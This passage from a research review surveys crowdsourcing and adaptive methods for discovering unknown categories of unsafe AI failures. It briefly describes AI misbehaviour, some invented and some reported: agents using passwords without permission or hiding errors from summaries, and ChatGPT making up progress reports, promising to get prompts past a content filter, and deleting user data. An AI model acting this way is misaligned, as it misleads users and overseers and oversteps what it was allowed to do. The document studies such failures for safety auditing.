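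The algorithm also depends on correct labels. If the workers in round 2 don't know the right dose, they will not mark D as false. The triple C, D and E, which produced the feature, would then count as unresolved, and the triple A, C and D would wrongly drop out.

### How many queries does it need?

Zou and colleagues analyse the algorithm under two simplified models, though they believe neither holds in practice. The table gives examples of the results.

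| Assumptions | Adaptive Triple | Triples chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tree with 24 features | 24 | at least 48 |
| The same tree, if raters always name the broadest feature | 24 | at least 576 |
| 20 independent features, each found in half the items | at most about 53 | at least about 7,500 |

In the first model, features form a binary tree. Every category splits into exactly two parts until only single items are left, so M features go with M + 2 items. Adaptive Triple then needs exactly M queries. For any three items, the smallest branch that contains them all splits with two items on one side and the third on the other, so the rater always has a feature to name. That feature is always new, because the algorithm skips triples that a known feature resolves. The algorithm also can't stop before it has found every feature, because each feature has at least one triple that only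 it resolves, made up of one item from each of the feature's two parts and one from the neighbouring branch.

With M items, a method that chooses its triples in advance needs at least M²/12 queries for an even chance of finding every category. This is because the narrowest category contains only two items, and a rater can't name it without seeing both. With 26 items, fewer than 1% of triples include that pair.

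The minimum rises to M³/24 if raters always give the broadest answer. Shown a goat, a kangaroo and a car, such a rater says that two are animals, while another might say that two are mammals. To get "used a password without permission" from the first rater, an investigator would have to show two cases of it alongside a different failure that also involved acting without permission. Otherwise the rater would say "acted without permission".

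Real categories can split into more than two subcategories, and then three items may have no feature that two of them share and the third lacks. For such trees, Zou and colleagues describe a more complicated algorithm that starts with pairs and then uses triples. If no category has more than D subcategories, the number of queries for N items grows roughly as N + MD² log M. But the hand-worked example doesn't fit any tree, because "an agent did it" and "it gave a false account" overlap without either containing the other.

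The second model allows overlap. Each item has a feature with probability p, whatever other features it has. The chance that exactly two items in a random triple have the feature is

q = 3p²(1 − p)

because any one of the three can be the item that lacks it. At p = 1/2, q is 3/8. On average, Adaptive Triple needs at most M/q queries to find M features, which for 20 features is about 53. (At p = 0.01, q is only about 0.0003, so an investigator has to gather rare failures before raters can usefully compare them.)

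The minimum for random triples is 1/(1 − q)^(M−1), or 1.6¹⁹ in this case. Zou and colleagues' proof of this minimum counts only triples in which the last missing feature is the only one a rater could name. This amounts to assuming that all raters notice features in the same order and that this one comes last. If raters instead chose at random among the features they could name, random triples would find all 20 after about 72 queries on average. Adaptive Triple would need about 23 in either case, well below the upper limit of 53. It could therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of anywhere from three to several hundred, depending on how strongly raters favour the same features.

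All these counts assume consistent labels, and the second model also assumes an unlimited supply of items. The counts exclude the work of labelling because Zou and colleagues wanted labels for every feature anyway.

### Results on signs, faces and products

Zou and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 sign-language clips, 100 photographs of faces and 100 pictures of ties, tiles and flags. Each method could put 35 naming queries to crowd workers. Five workers then labelled the items for each feature, and the majority decided each label. The table gives the average number of distinct features each method found, with the standard error after the ± sign.

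| Collection | Adaptive Triple | Random triples | Adaptive pairs | Tagging single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language clips | 24.5 ± 3.8 | 12.5 ± 0.4 | 11.5 ± 1.1 | 9 ± 0.4 |
| Photographs of faces | 25.3 ± 0.3 | 18.7 ± 2.7 | 14.5 ± 1.8 | 13 ± 0.7 |
| Ties, tiles and flags | 19 ± 1.4 | 14 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 12 ± 0.4 |

Adaptive Triple found about twice as many features as random triples on the signs, and a third more on the other two collections. Zou and colleagues report only two runs of each experiment, so the standard errors are rough. Two of the averages for faces can't be the mean of two whole numbers, so there may have been a third run. Still, Adaptive Triple came first on all three collections.

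The adaptive pairs method, which asks for a feature that one of two items has and the other lacks, ran out of questions. After the three rounds above, the features would separate every pair of failures except A and H, B and F, and E and G. Asking how E differs from G can't reveal what they have in common.

The count has two weaknesses as a measure of discovery. A feature counted only if at least 10% of the items had it and at least 10% lacked it, so finding a rare feature did not raise the count. Two features were treated as distinct if their labels differed on at least 10% of the items, so "male" and "female" counted as two features although they make the same distinction.

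Zou and colleagues' other measure avoids the second problem. It is the share of the collection that the features found so far can't distinguish from a typical item, counting the item itself. For the eight failures, this share falls from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 22% over the three rounds. On the sign clips, Adaptive Triple needed 13 queries to reach 5%, while random triples needed 31.

For AI outputs, labelling would take far longer than naming. If all 35 queries produce a feature, five workers have to make 17,500 yes-or-no judgements about 100 items. Zou and colleagues' workers took less than a second for each, or under five hours altogether. At one minute per AI output, the same number of judgements would take about 290 hours, whereas reading the outputs for the 35 naming queries would take less than two. Raters could save time by judging several features each time they read an output,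 but Adaptive Triple needs the labels for one feature before it chooses the next triple. An investigator could compromise by collecting a few names at a time and having raters label the outputs for all of them together.

### Failures that raters overlook

Adaptive Triple can remove an obvious feature only if the collection includes suitable triples. Suppose all raters notice features in the same order, and each feature is present in half the outputs. They will name the least noticeable feature only when no other feature separates two outputs from the third. With 20 features, this is true of about one triple in 20,000, and 100 outputs make 161,700 triples, so a few suitable ones should exist. With 40 features, it is true of about one triple in 240 million, and even 1,000 outputs make only 166 million triples. Raters might then never name the feature, even if they answered every possible query.

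Zou and colleagues prove that for raters like these, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If raters pick at random from the features that apply, it grows only logarithmically, because the investigator can show the same triple to several people and get different answers. Real groups of raters fall between these two cases. A better algorithm reduces the number of queries, but only a more varied group of raters or a larger collection can reveal a feature that the usual raters would always mention last.

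Some unsafe failures are probably in that position. If an agent leaves an error out of its summary (H), the summary looks fine, and a chatbot that urges a lonely user to drop their friends (G) may sound warm and supportive. Raters who compare such outputs may mention tone or topic long before they mention harm.

Some evidence suggests that different people notice different harms in AI outputs. *Whose View of Safety? (2025)* grouped raters of AI-generated images by background and compared their verdicts. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups had marked as safe. White raters missed 17 that others had flagged. In *Just a strange pic (2025)*, women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, both for harm to themselves and to others. Raters in both studies scored images and did not name new categories, so the results only indirectly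 support using a varied group to find new categories. For other failures, such as a wrong drug dose, expertise may matter more than background.

Investigators could also choose examples that the known features fail to explain. *AdaFlock* (Takahama et al., 2018) showed workers examples that the current classifier got wrong and asked for features that would help classify them. This method found informative features in fewer rounds. An investigator could similarly look for outputs that raters consider unsafe but that fit no existing description.

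Discarding descriptions just because few raters give them would be a mistake. Patterson and colleagues dropped any attribute that came up in fewer than 1% of trials, which is reasonable for describing photographs but could remove the harms that a safety taxonomy lacks. How often people mention a feature is still informative. When Tversky had people list the features of 12 vehicles, counts of shared and distinguishing features had a correlation of 0.72 with other people's similarity ratings. Taking account of how many people had listed each feature raised the correlation to 0.87. But Tversky warns that people may mention a feature often simply because it is easy to recall or put into words.

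Cheng and Bernstein found that how often workers suggest a feature can be a poor guide to its importance. Across six tasks, workers made an average of 334 suggestions per task, which a computer and other workers reduced to about 42 features. The number of workers who suggested a feature was only weakly related to how well it predicted the right answer, and workers' own rankings of importance were no better than chance. For example, repetition was the best predictor of a popular joke, but workers on average ranked it last. They also acknowledge that their method may never capture a feature that is hard to think of.

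A statistical model can partly correct for people or machines seldom mentioning some features. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had a language model compare pairs of invented cover letters and name the differences. They then estimated how readily the model mentions each feature, separately from how much the letters differ on it. This keeps a feature from looking unimportant just because the model rarely mentions it, but it can't help with a feature that never comes up.

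Labelling can also hide a feature that somebody has already named. Suppose one rater spots a subtle form of bias that 30% of workers can recognise in any given output. A majority of five workers would then recognise it in only 16% of the outputs that have it, though the label's description might raise that figure by telling workers what to look for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* warns that majority votes can erase minority views of harm, and recommends preserving disagreement where appropriate. For a newly named failure, an investigator could keep all five answers and have someone examine any output that even one worker marked.

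## How are categories formed when raters sort by different criteria?

Raters can agree on every fact about a failure and still put it in different groups. If one rater sorts the eight invented failures by what they harm and another by what the AI did wrong, they will group 11 of the 28 pairs differently.

A majority vote on each pair doesn't solve this. Suppose a third rater separates agents from chatbots. Two of the three raters then put A with B, and two put A with C, but only one puts B with C. No set of separate groups fits these majorities, even though each rater sorted consistently.

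People sort by different criteria even when the material is simple. In *It's just a matter of perspective(s)*, Jain, Seo and colleagues (2016) asked 20 crowd workers to sort 25 images of shapes that varied in colour and size. Of these workers, 85% sorted by shape, 10% by colour and 5% by size. Those who sorted by shape also differed in how finely they divided it, with some grouping polygons together and others separating triangles from rectangles. AI failures vary in more ways than coloured shapes do, so raters would probably disagree more. Each rater would also see only part of the collection, and a rater who sees no case of an AI acting without permission can't make a group for it.

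### From sorts to pairs

Gomes and colleagues developed Bayesian crowdclustering, a method for combining sorts like these. It labels each pair of items in a sort as "same" or "different", rather than trying to match one rater's groups with another's. A sort of 20 items gives 190 labels, and a sort of 36 gives 630.

The sets that raters sort have to share some items, because otherwise nothing would connect the groups from different sets. For two of their collections, Gomes and colleagues put each item in about six different sets and gave every set to five workers. Doing the same for 1,000 AI outputs in sets of 20 would take 300 sets and 1,500 sorts. At one minute per output, raters would spend 500 hours reading, compared with 1,750 hours for the 35,000 triplets estimated earlier. They would compare at most 57,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, and the method would estimate the rest.

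Jain and colleagues object that splitting a sort into pairs loses its overall structure. Bayesian crowdclustering keeps some of that information by recording which rater gave each label, but it assumes that each rater always uses the same criterion. Someone who sorts by harm in one task and by behaviour in the next will just look inconsistent.

### Atomic clusters

The method gives each output a position on a map and gives each rater a personal rule for classifying pairs. The probability that rater *j* puts outputs *a* and *b* together is

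P(same) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = x_aᵀ W_j x_b + τ_j

Here x_a and x_b are the two positions. The weight matrix W_j describes which directions on the map matter to the rater, and τ_j (tau) is the rater's bias towards putting things together.

Suppose the map has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a failure harms a person and −1 if it harms work, data or systems. The second is 1 if the AI gave a false account and −1 if it did something else. D is at (1, 1), A at (−1, 1) and E at (1, −1). A rater who sorts by what was harmed might have a weight of 3 on the first coordinate, 0 on the second and no bias. For D and E, s is 3, so this rater puts them together with a probability of 95%. For D and A, s is −3 and the probability is 5%. A rater with the two weights swapped usually puts D with A and apart from E. A negative bias describes a rater who makes many small groups.

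In practice, a computer estimates the positions, weights and biases from the pair labels. It then divides the points into clusters, estimating how many there are. Gomes and colleagues used four coordinates because adding more produced no further clusters. As with the maps made from triplets, the computer finds a good solution that may not be the best one.

Gomes and colleagues call the results *atomic* clusters, because they are small enough to be joined into any rater's groups. Two criteria that each divide the failures in two give four atomic clusters:

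| | Gave a false account | Did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Harms work, data or systems | A, C, H | B, F |
| Harms a person | D | E, G |

Joining the clusters in each row gives the groups made by the rater who sorts by harm, and joining the clusters in each column gives those made by the rater who looks for false accounts. The investigator no longer has to choose between the two raters' placements of D.

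The method also estimates how likely each rater is to put any two atomic clusters together, which helps show how that person sorts. In an experiment with photographs of places, one worker who had done 74 tasks kept most of the clusters apart. Another, who had done 15, put all the indoor scenes together. A third answered largely at random.

Each new criterion that splits the outputs into two groups can double the number of atomic clusters. With many criteria, most clusters would be too small to show that a failure recurs, so the approach suits a collection that raters divide in only a few ways.

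### Results on photographs

Gomes and colleagues compared their clusters with an expert's categories. They used a measure called variation of information, which is 0 when two groupings are identical and rises as they diverge. The table shows the results for 1,354 photographs of ten bird species and 3,845 photographs of stoneflies, a kind of insect.

| Method | Birds | Stoneflies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian crowdclustering | 1.10 | 2.45 |
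| The same method, treating all workers as one person | 1.72 | 2.74 |
| Cluster ensembles | 1.26 | 3.84 |
| Consensus by matrix factorisation | 1.50 | 4.57 |

The last two methods, which are older ways to combine groupings, did worse even though Gomes and colleagues gave them the correct number of categories. Modelling each worker separately improved the results for both collections. But workers had instructions to sort by species, so the improvement may reflect differences in skill rather than criteria.

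Jain and colleagues tested differing criteria more directly by giving Bayesian crowdclustering five sortings of the coloured shapes, two by shape, two by colour and one by size. It returned three clusters: small shapes, big triangles and big rectangles. They count this as a failure because the clusters mix criteria. Atomic clusters are supposed to mix criteria, but a full set would also have split the small shapes and separated the colours. Five sortings may be too few to estimate how each worker sorts.

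The other items in a task also affect the categories. When workers sorted 36 photographs of mostly outdoor places, the method put kitchens, living rooms and offices in one cluster. Gomes and colleagues then ran it again on that cluster alone, and it separated all three. Repeating this with a cluster of mountains produced no consistent division. Workers divided a cluster of highways by the number of cars, which the expert's categories did not do. For AI failures, a first round might group false accounts together, and a second round within that group might separate invented test results from wrong medical facts.

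Larger sets give raters more context but are harder to sort. *Clustering Without Knowing How To* (Likhobaba, Fedulov and Ustalov, 2022) applied the same method to pictures of clothes and found that sets of three to eight worked best. In larger sets, workers failed to group all the similar items. Raters may be able to sort even fewer agent records at once.

Likhobaba and colleagues also checked the clusters without an expert's answer. They added an item from another cluster and asked new workers to pick out the intruder. Workers found it 83% of the time with a set of 2,000 dresses and 88% of the time with a set of 87 shoes. An investigator could use this test on AI failures, though it is a weak check on whether a cluster is too broad. A wrong drug dose would probably stand out among cases of deleted data even if the deletions had several causes.

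### Adding one output at a time

Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi (2023), in *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, use adaptive selection to build the clusters from same-or-different queries. Their method, Active Crowdclustering, works as follows:

1. Make a cluster from one randomly chosen item.
2. Take a new item and compare it with a randomly chosen member of an existing cluster.
3. Put the same question to different raters until it is clear whether most of them would say "same".
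4. If they would, add the item to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
5. If the item fits no cluster, start a new one with it.

Step 3 uses a margin of error around the share of raters who have said "same", and the questions stop once the whole margin lies above or below one half. Checking an ordinary margin of error after every answer would make a false result more likely, so Chen and colleagues use a wider margin that stays valid however often they check. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, so a 60–40 split takes about 16 times as many answers as a 90–10 split.

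Chen and colleagues prove that the method recovers every cluster exactly, with a probability of failure that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* items. For *K* clusters, the number of queries is at most on the order of

(nK/Δ²) log(n log(1/Δ))

where Δ (delta) measures how far raters' answers are from an even split. Nobody has to know *K* or the error rate beforehand. The proof does assume that each item belongs to one true cluster and that raters answer independently. It also assumes that every rater is more likely than not to be right about any pair.

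The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments with real workers, which used margin settings outside the range in the proof. Chen and colleagues also stopped collecting answers to a question after 80, and set aside any picture they still could not place.

The experiments used two collections of photographs. Dogs3 has 473 of three breeds, with at least 150 of each, and Birds20 has 125 of 20 species, with three to ten of each. The baselines were passive methods, which choose all their queries before receiving any answers.

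| Collection and method | Answers collected | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs3, active | 43,572 | 1.85 |
| Dogs3, passive | 17,626 | 0.23 |
| Birds20, active | 15,160 | 0.88 |
| Birds20, passive, every pair once | 7,750 | 1.64 |
| Birds20, passive, 5,054 pairs three times | 15,162 | 1.64 |

The passive method was far better on the dogs, with 40% as many answers. Active Crowdclustering found the three breeds but also made several tiny clusters, including groups of poodles that looked different from the other poodles, and it could not place 134 photographs. On the birds, it found 20 clusters, while the passive methods found 6 and 11.

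### Why small categories disappear

The birds were difficult for passive methods because each species had few photographs. Suppose raters compare every pair among 400 outputs once. They say "same" for 80% of pairs that belong together and, by mistake, for 20% of the others. An output that belongs with no others would get about 80 mistaken "same" answers, give or take 8. Belonging to a category of ten adds only about five "same" answers, which is too few to notice, while belonging to a category of 100 adds about 59.

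Clustering programs can do better than this simple count because they use the pattern of answers as well as the totals. But the known methods that run in a reasonable time still need each cluster to contain at least roughly the square root of the total number of items. That minimum is about 20 for 400 outputs, 32 for 1,000 and 100 for 10,000. Many computer scientists suspect that no fast passive method can do much better, but nobody has proved it. In Birds20, the minimum is about 11, and every species fell below it.

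*Clustering with Non-adaptive Subset Queries* (2024) shows that even with perfect answers, finding three clusters among *n* outputs takes on the order of *n*² questions about pairs if the questions are all chosen in advance. Suppose 998 of 1,000 outputs belong to one category, and the other two may or may not belong together. Only a question about those two can settle whether they do, and an investigator who doesn't know which two they are has to ask about nearly every pair. The paper also shows that questions about larger sets help, which favours sorting.

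Active Crowdclustering avoids the square-root limit because it can focus its questions where they are most useful, such as by repeatedly comparing an output with one member of a three-member category until the result is clear. Another way to avoid the limit is to remove the large clusters first. *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering* (2013) proves that a program can recover a large cluster whatever the size of the small ones, then direct new queries to the remaining items.

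An investigator looking for unknown unsafe failures should expect small categories, which is a good reason to use adaptive selection. But the method needs many answers. Birds20 took about 121 per photograph. At that rate, 125 AI outputs would take about 505 hours if raters spent two minutes reading each pair. The number of answers needed also rises with the number of categories, because a new output may have to be compared with all of them.

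### One true grouping or several?

Active Crowdclustering treats disagreement as error, whereas Bayesian crowdclustering can treat it as evidence of different criteria. Suppose 60% of raters sort by harm and 40% by what the AI did wrong. When raters compare D with A, 60% say "different", so with enough answers Active Crowdclustering separates them. It produces the taxonomy by harm with no sign that a large minority would have made another, and collecting more answers only makes that result look more certain.

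If raters divide evenly, the question about D and A may never be settled. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an item that stayed undecided like this for every cluster went into the set of difficult cases. That set would be worth reading because it might contain the failures that connect two taxonomies. It could also contain failures that raters lack the knowledge to judge, such as a wrong drug dose.

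*Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations* (2026) works out the minimum number of pair queries needed for a given level of confidence. Like earlier theory, it assumes that there is one correct grouping and that answers are right more often than not.

Bayesian crowdclustering chooses its sets at random, so a rater is unlikely to see two members of a small category together. If a category has ten members among 1,000 outputs, a rater who sorts a set of 20 containing one member has a 16% chance of seeing another. It therefore makes sense to begin with sorts, which reveal the criteria raters use, and then ask same-or-different queries that state one criterion, such as "Did the AI do the same thing wrong in both?" Chen and colleagues also suggest combining passive and active methods, but they haven't done so.

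Some investigators may have only comparisons of three items. In *Crowdsourced correlation clustering with relative distance comparisons*, Ukkonen (2017) looks for clusters that fit as many answers as possible, without first making a map. If a rater says that *c* is the odd one out, a good grouping puts *a* and *b* together and *c* elsewhere. Some answers conflict with the grouping even when raters make no mistakes, because a rater shown A, C and H has to choose an odd one out although all three are false accounts. If the eight failures are grouped by what the AI did wrong, 20 of the 56 possible triples contain either three failures of the same kind or three of different kinds.

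Ukkonen's method did at least as well as Bayesian crowdclustering in 97% of 924 simulated tests. However, he ran Bayesian crowdclustering mostly with its default settings and gave it comparisons instead of full sorts. His method had trouble with many small groups. With 160 items in 16 clusters, 1% of all possible triples and 10% of answers wrong, it found about three clusters. Like Active Crowdclustering, it returns only one grouping.

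### Choosing the commonest criterion or keeping them all

Jain and colleagues designed a system called ORCHESTRA to find the criterion that most raters prefer. It looks for the largest number of sorts that fit into a single tree, in which any two groups either share no items or sit one inside the other. A sort that separates false accounts from everything else fits in the same tree as one that also divides up the rest. A sort by harm doesn't fit, because the false accounts include D but not E or G. The system then chooses the level of detail in the best tree that most raters used.

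On 115 photographs from 20 categories, ORCHESTRA kept 17 categories whole, while Bayesian crowdclustering kept 3. ORCHESTRA also has raters sort only part of the collection. Raters then add the remaining items to groups that already contain examples, which costs about a sixth as much per item.

ORCHESTRA discards the less common criteria, which is a drawback for safety. If 85% of raters sort failures by topic and 5% by harm, the taxonomy will group failures by topic. An investigator could set aside the sorts that fit the first tree and run the method again on the rest, if enough raters used the second criterion.

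Other methods keep several groupings from the start. *Multiple Clustering Views from Multiple Uncertain Experts* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) learns each expert's way of dividing the data and the resulting clusters together, and gives more weight to confident experts. The paper tests this on disease subtypes, among other data. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a separate map for each criterion, such as colour or shape, and can place a new object on every map without further comparisons. Failure D could be next to failure A on one map and next to failure E on another.

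### Building a taxonomy from labels

All the methods so far produce groups that somebody still has to name. *Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013) starts with the names. Workers suggest a name for each item, and other workers vote for the best suggestions. A third set of workers decides which of the surviving names apply to each item. A program then removes names with fewer than two items, merges names that apply to nearly the same items, and places a narrow name under a broad one if more than 75% of the narrow name's items also belong to the broad one.

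As with features, an item can have several labels, so workers with different criteria don't have to agree. "Encouraged a harmful choice" applies only to E and G, so the program would place it under the broader label "harms a person". It could also wrongly place it under "chatbot", because both examples happen to involve chatbots. Chilton and colleagues saw similar mistakes, such as the program putting "commitment" under "prioritizing" because the same productivity tips mentioned both.

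Chilton and colleagues tested Cascade on three sets of written advice, each containing 22 to 100 pieces. Written advice is closer to chatbot replies than photographs are. About 50% of Cascade's categories matched a category from at least one of four experts, compared with 55% for the experts' own categories. Chilton and colleagues judged the matches themselves. Crowd workers spent about six times as long on the task as a typical expert.

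Before settling on this design, Chilton and colleagues asked workers to name categories that fitted at least two of eight to ten items. The answers were often as broad as "good tips". The workers were not asked for something that another item lacked. Zou and colleagues' two-out-of-three query includes that requirement, which rules out such answers even though the query also asks what items share.

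Deciding which labels apply to each item takes the most work. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, reduced the number of votes needed by asking first about the labels whose answers should reveal the most, and by using the tendency of some labels to occur together. On 100 items with 33 possible labels, 16 votes per item gave about the same accuracy as Cascade's 165. However, the program had learned these patterns from 99 items that workers had already labelled, so a new project would need to label many items before it saw this saving.

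Workers in that experiment recognised 76% of the labels that applied and rejected 98% of those that didn't. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely for every label, Cascade's final rule, which requires four of five workers to agree, would miss about 35% of the labels that apply. A simple majority would miss about 9%, but would accept more labels that don't apply.

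## How are rare failures gathered for raters to compare?

Raters can only sort, compare or label the outputs they are shown, and most outputs from a working AI system contain no failure. If an investigator drew the outputs at random, raters would almost never see two cases of the same rare failure together.

Zou and colleagues' formula, q = 3p²(1 − p), gives the chance that a triple is usable, meaning that exactly two of its three outputs have a feature found in a share p of all outputs. The table applies the formula to different values of p to show how rarely triples are usable when a feature is rare. The last column assumes that reading an output takes one minute.

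| Share of outputs with the feature | Random triples per usable one | Outputs to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 10 | 31 | half an hour |
| 1% | about 3,400 | 10,100 | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | about 330,000 | 1 million | 16,700 hours |

Raters could save reading time by comparing the same outputs in many combinations, but few of those combinations would include two cases of a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of outputs, 2,000 outputs contain two cases on average. Those outputs make 1.3 billion triples, and only about 2,000 of the triples include both cases. Adaptive selection can skip the triples that known features explain, but it can't identify which of the remaining triples include both cases.

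Investigators therefore need enrichment, which means selecting outputs so that failures are more common among them than in ordinary use. While a failure is rare, q grows with the square of p, so making the failure ten times as common makes usable triples about 100 times as common. The value of q peaks at 4/9, when two-thirds of the outputs have the feature. Further enrichment lowers q, which reaches zero when every output has the feature, because raters then have nothing to contrast the failure with.

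Enrichment also biases which categories raters can find. Suppose two failures each occur in 0.1% of outputs, and a filter keeps 1% of all outputs. If the filter keeps half the cases of the first failure, that failure makes up 5% of the filtered set, and about one random triple in 140 is usable for finding it. If it keeps only 1% of the cases of the second, that failure still makes up 0.1% of the set, and still only about one triple in 330,000 is usable. Raters would probably find the first failure and miss the second, even though both were equally common before filtering, and the finished taxonomy would give no sign of the bias.

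### Reports from people who see failures

One way to collect failures is to ask people to report them. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied people's short descriptions of how or why an AI system went wrong. Their work covered image models, so the results concern ordinary errors, not unsafe behaviour. They collected 163 reports about a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, and 55 about a model that writes captions. Each crowd worker described the model's errors on three images. They also tried short tags, but these lost details such as what someone in the picture was doing.

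They then built Deblinder, a program that extracts common phrases from the reports and places phrases with similar meanings together on a map. Ten AI practitioners used it to work out which photographs the glasses model fails on. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested that something covered the eyes. All ten worked from the same 163 reports, so their agreement shows that those reports contained clear patterns, but a new set might not contain the same ones.

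Even many similar reports don't prove that a model has a particular weakness. People report only failures, so the glasses model may be right about most people with clear rims. The explanations people give may also be wrong. For example, the people with clear rims may all have worn their glasses low on the face, which may have caused the errors. Deblinder lets a developer test an explanation by running the model on new photographs that fit it, or by editing a photograph and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

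Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the glasses model with extra photographs covering the weaknesses practitioners had named most often. This improved the model more than adding a similar number of other photographs did, at almost every training set size, so the practitioners had found weaknesses that affected the model's performance.

Workers in the experiment saw only images that Cabrera and colleagues already knew to be errors, so the experiment did not test whether people can notice failures themselves, as users of an AI system must. Noticing them would be the hardest step with unsafe failures, because a wrong drug dose (D) or a hidden error (H) is much harder to spot than whether a person is wearing glasses. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that reports work best when people can understand the system's inputs and outputs, although experts such as radiologists could report on more difficult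 material.

### Searching near known failures

An investigator can also go looking for failures. In adaptive testing, a program proposes test cases, a person marks the ones that the AI system fails, and the program proposes more cases like those. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool of this kind for image models, called AdaVision. It works as follows:

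1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign".
2. The program finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion and runs the model on them.
3. The user marks a few of the model's answers as right, wrong or off-topic.
4. The program searches again, using both the description and the pictures that the model got wrong.

A language model also suggests new descriptions based on those that have produced many failures. Forty people with training in machine learning found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that did not adapt. Twelve found at least two different weaknesses using AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version.

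A strong image classifier got 1.3% of pictures wrong when they came from plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". For descriptions that people developed with AdaVision, it got 28.5% of new pictures wrong. At the higher rate, a random triple would contain exactly two failures about once in 6 draws, instead of once in 1,900. Descriptions from an automatic method of grouping errors had failure rates of only 7% to 9%.

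*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar tool for text, called AdaTest++. The user asks a language model to write test cases of a certain kind, such as news about female priests, and marks the results. Six industry practitioners each used it for half an hour and found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Three tested a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a question-answering bot. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing cases for the labelling program and 64% of those for the bot.

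The AI systems in both studies are now several generations old, but the way people searched is still relevant. One participant asked the bot arithmetic questions because a children's maths textbook was nearby, and another asked about restaurants in Seattle. The three who tested the labelling program started with a list of 13 topics, such as age and body type, and did no open exploration. This suggests that investigators who want new categories should not give people a list at the start.

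The failures that adaptive testing adds to a set resemble something a person or a language model has already thought of. If neither thinks to test whether an agent will use a password that nobody gave it (F), the program never gets a first failure to build on. Invented test cases also don't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

AdaTest++ lets users mark a result as "not sure", which would be especially useful for collecting outputs to compare. Those testing the bot marked about 13% of their saved cases this way. Such cases may lie on the border between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so raters' disagreements about them could show where a category needs a clearer definition.

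### Conversations that upset the user

Researchers who search records of real conversations don't have to imagine a failure in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such search at OpenAI. Language-model judges, which assess outputs in place of human raters, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. They also grouped the problems into common themes.

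Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Doubling a failure's share from 0.1% to 0.2% makes usable triples four times as common, but still only one triple in 84,000 is usable. The judges' diagnoses therefore have to provide most of the enrichment, unless the failure upsets users much more often than other violations do.

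Sheahan gives seven examples of what the judges found.

| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted | Relation to the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted on details of the wrong earthquake, using out-of-date sources | Questioned the answer several times | Violation |
| Helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry | Became anxious about getting a response from her | Violation |
| Promised background work and made up progress reports | Grew frustrated after waiting for hours | Violation |
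| Wrote a message asking someone for a gift card, after first advising against it | Asked for increasingly intense pleas for money | Probably no violation, but possible misuse by the user |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter | Grew frustrated when they failed | Violation |
| Wrote spreadsheet code that deleted whole rows, without checking what the user meant | Reported losing all their data | Minor violation |
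| Ended eight replies in a row with the same offer | Asked it to stop | Borderline |

The third example shows the same failure as C in the invented set. The sixth resembles B, except that the user ran the code. In five of the seven, the user was unhappy with ChatGPT's own work. The gift-card message might have been part of a scam, and Sheahan calls it fortunate that the user's mood led to its discovery. A calm scammer would not have attracted attention. The request about the girl has a similar problem, because the person most at risk was not in the conversation.

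OpenAI also compared judges' assessments with those of human experts. The test set combined ordinary conversations with ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it contained more problems than normal traffic. Judges scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by two older OpenAI models, o3 and then o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, a measure that rewards finding real problems and penalises false alarms. The newer models did better mainly because they missed fewer problems.

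This comparison shows that newer models are better at recognising failures in the conversations they read, but it does not measure how many failures the search misses because the user stayed happy. Sheahan also reports that the judges' themes reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5's less warm tone. That is a useful check on the method, though finding known differences is easier than finding a category nobody has described.

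### Complaints in public

Public complaints can come from people who never used the AI system that harmed them. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected 575,000 of these posts about harm from AI, including some that expressed serious anxiety about it.

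Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their results imply that it was wrong about 15 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected ones. They report that the model caught 97% of the relevant posts in this sample. But it rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted, so errors among rejected posts matter more in the full collection than in the sample. If one in 50 of all rejected posts was relevant, the model caught only about 80% of relevant posts and missed about 100,000, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single error.

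A language model then turned the posts into a taxonomy with 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Two researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which organises risks from expert sources into 24 types. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, which were broad concerns about society such as the centralisation of power. It also included harms that MIT's did not, such as grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion. It divided privacy into four subcategories, including training on people's data without their consent.

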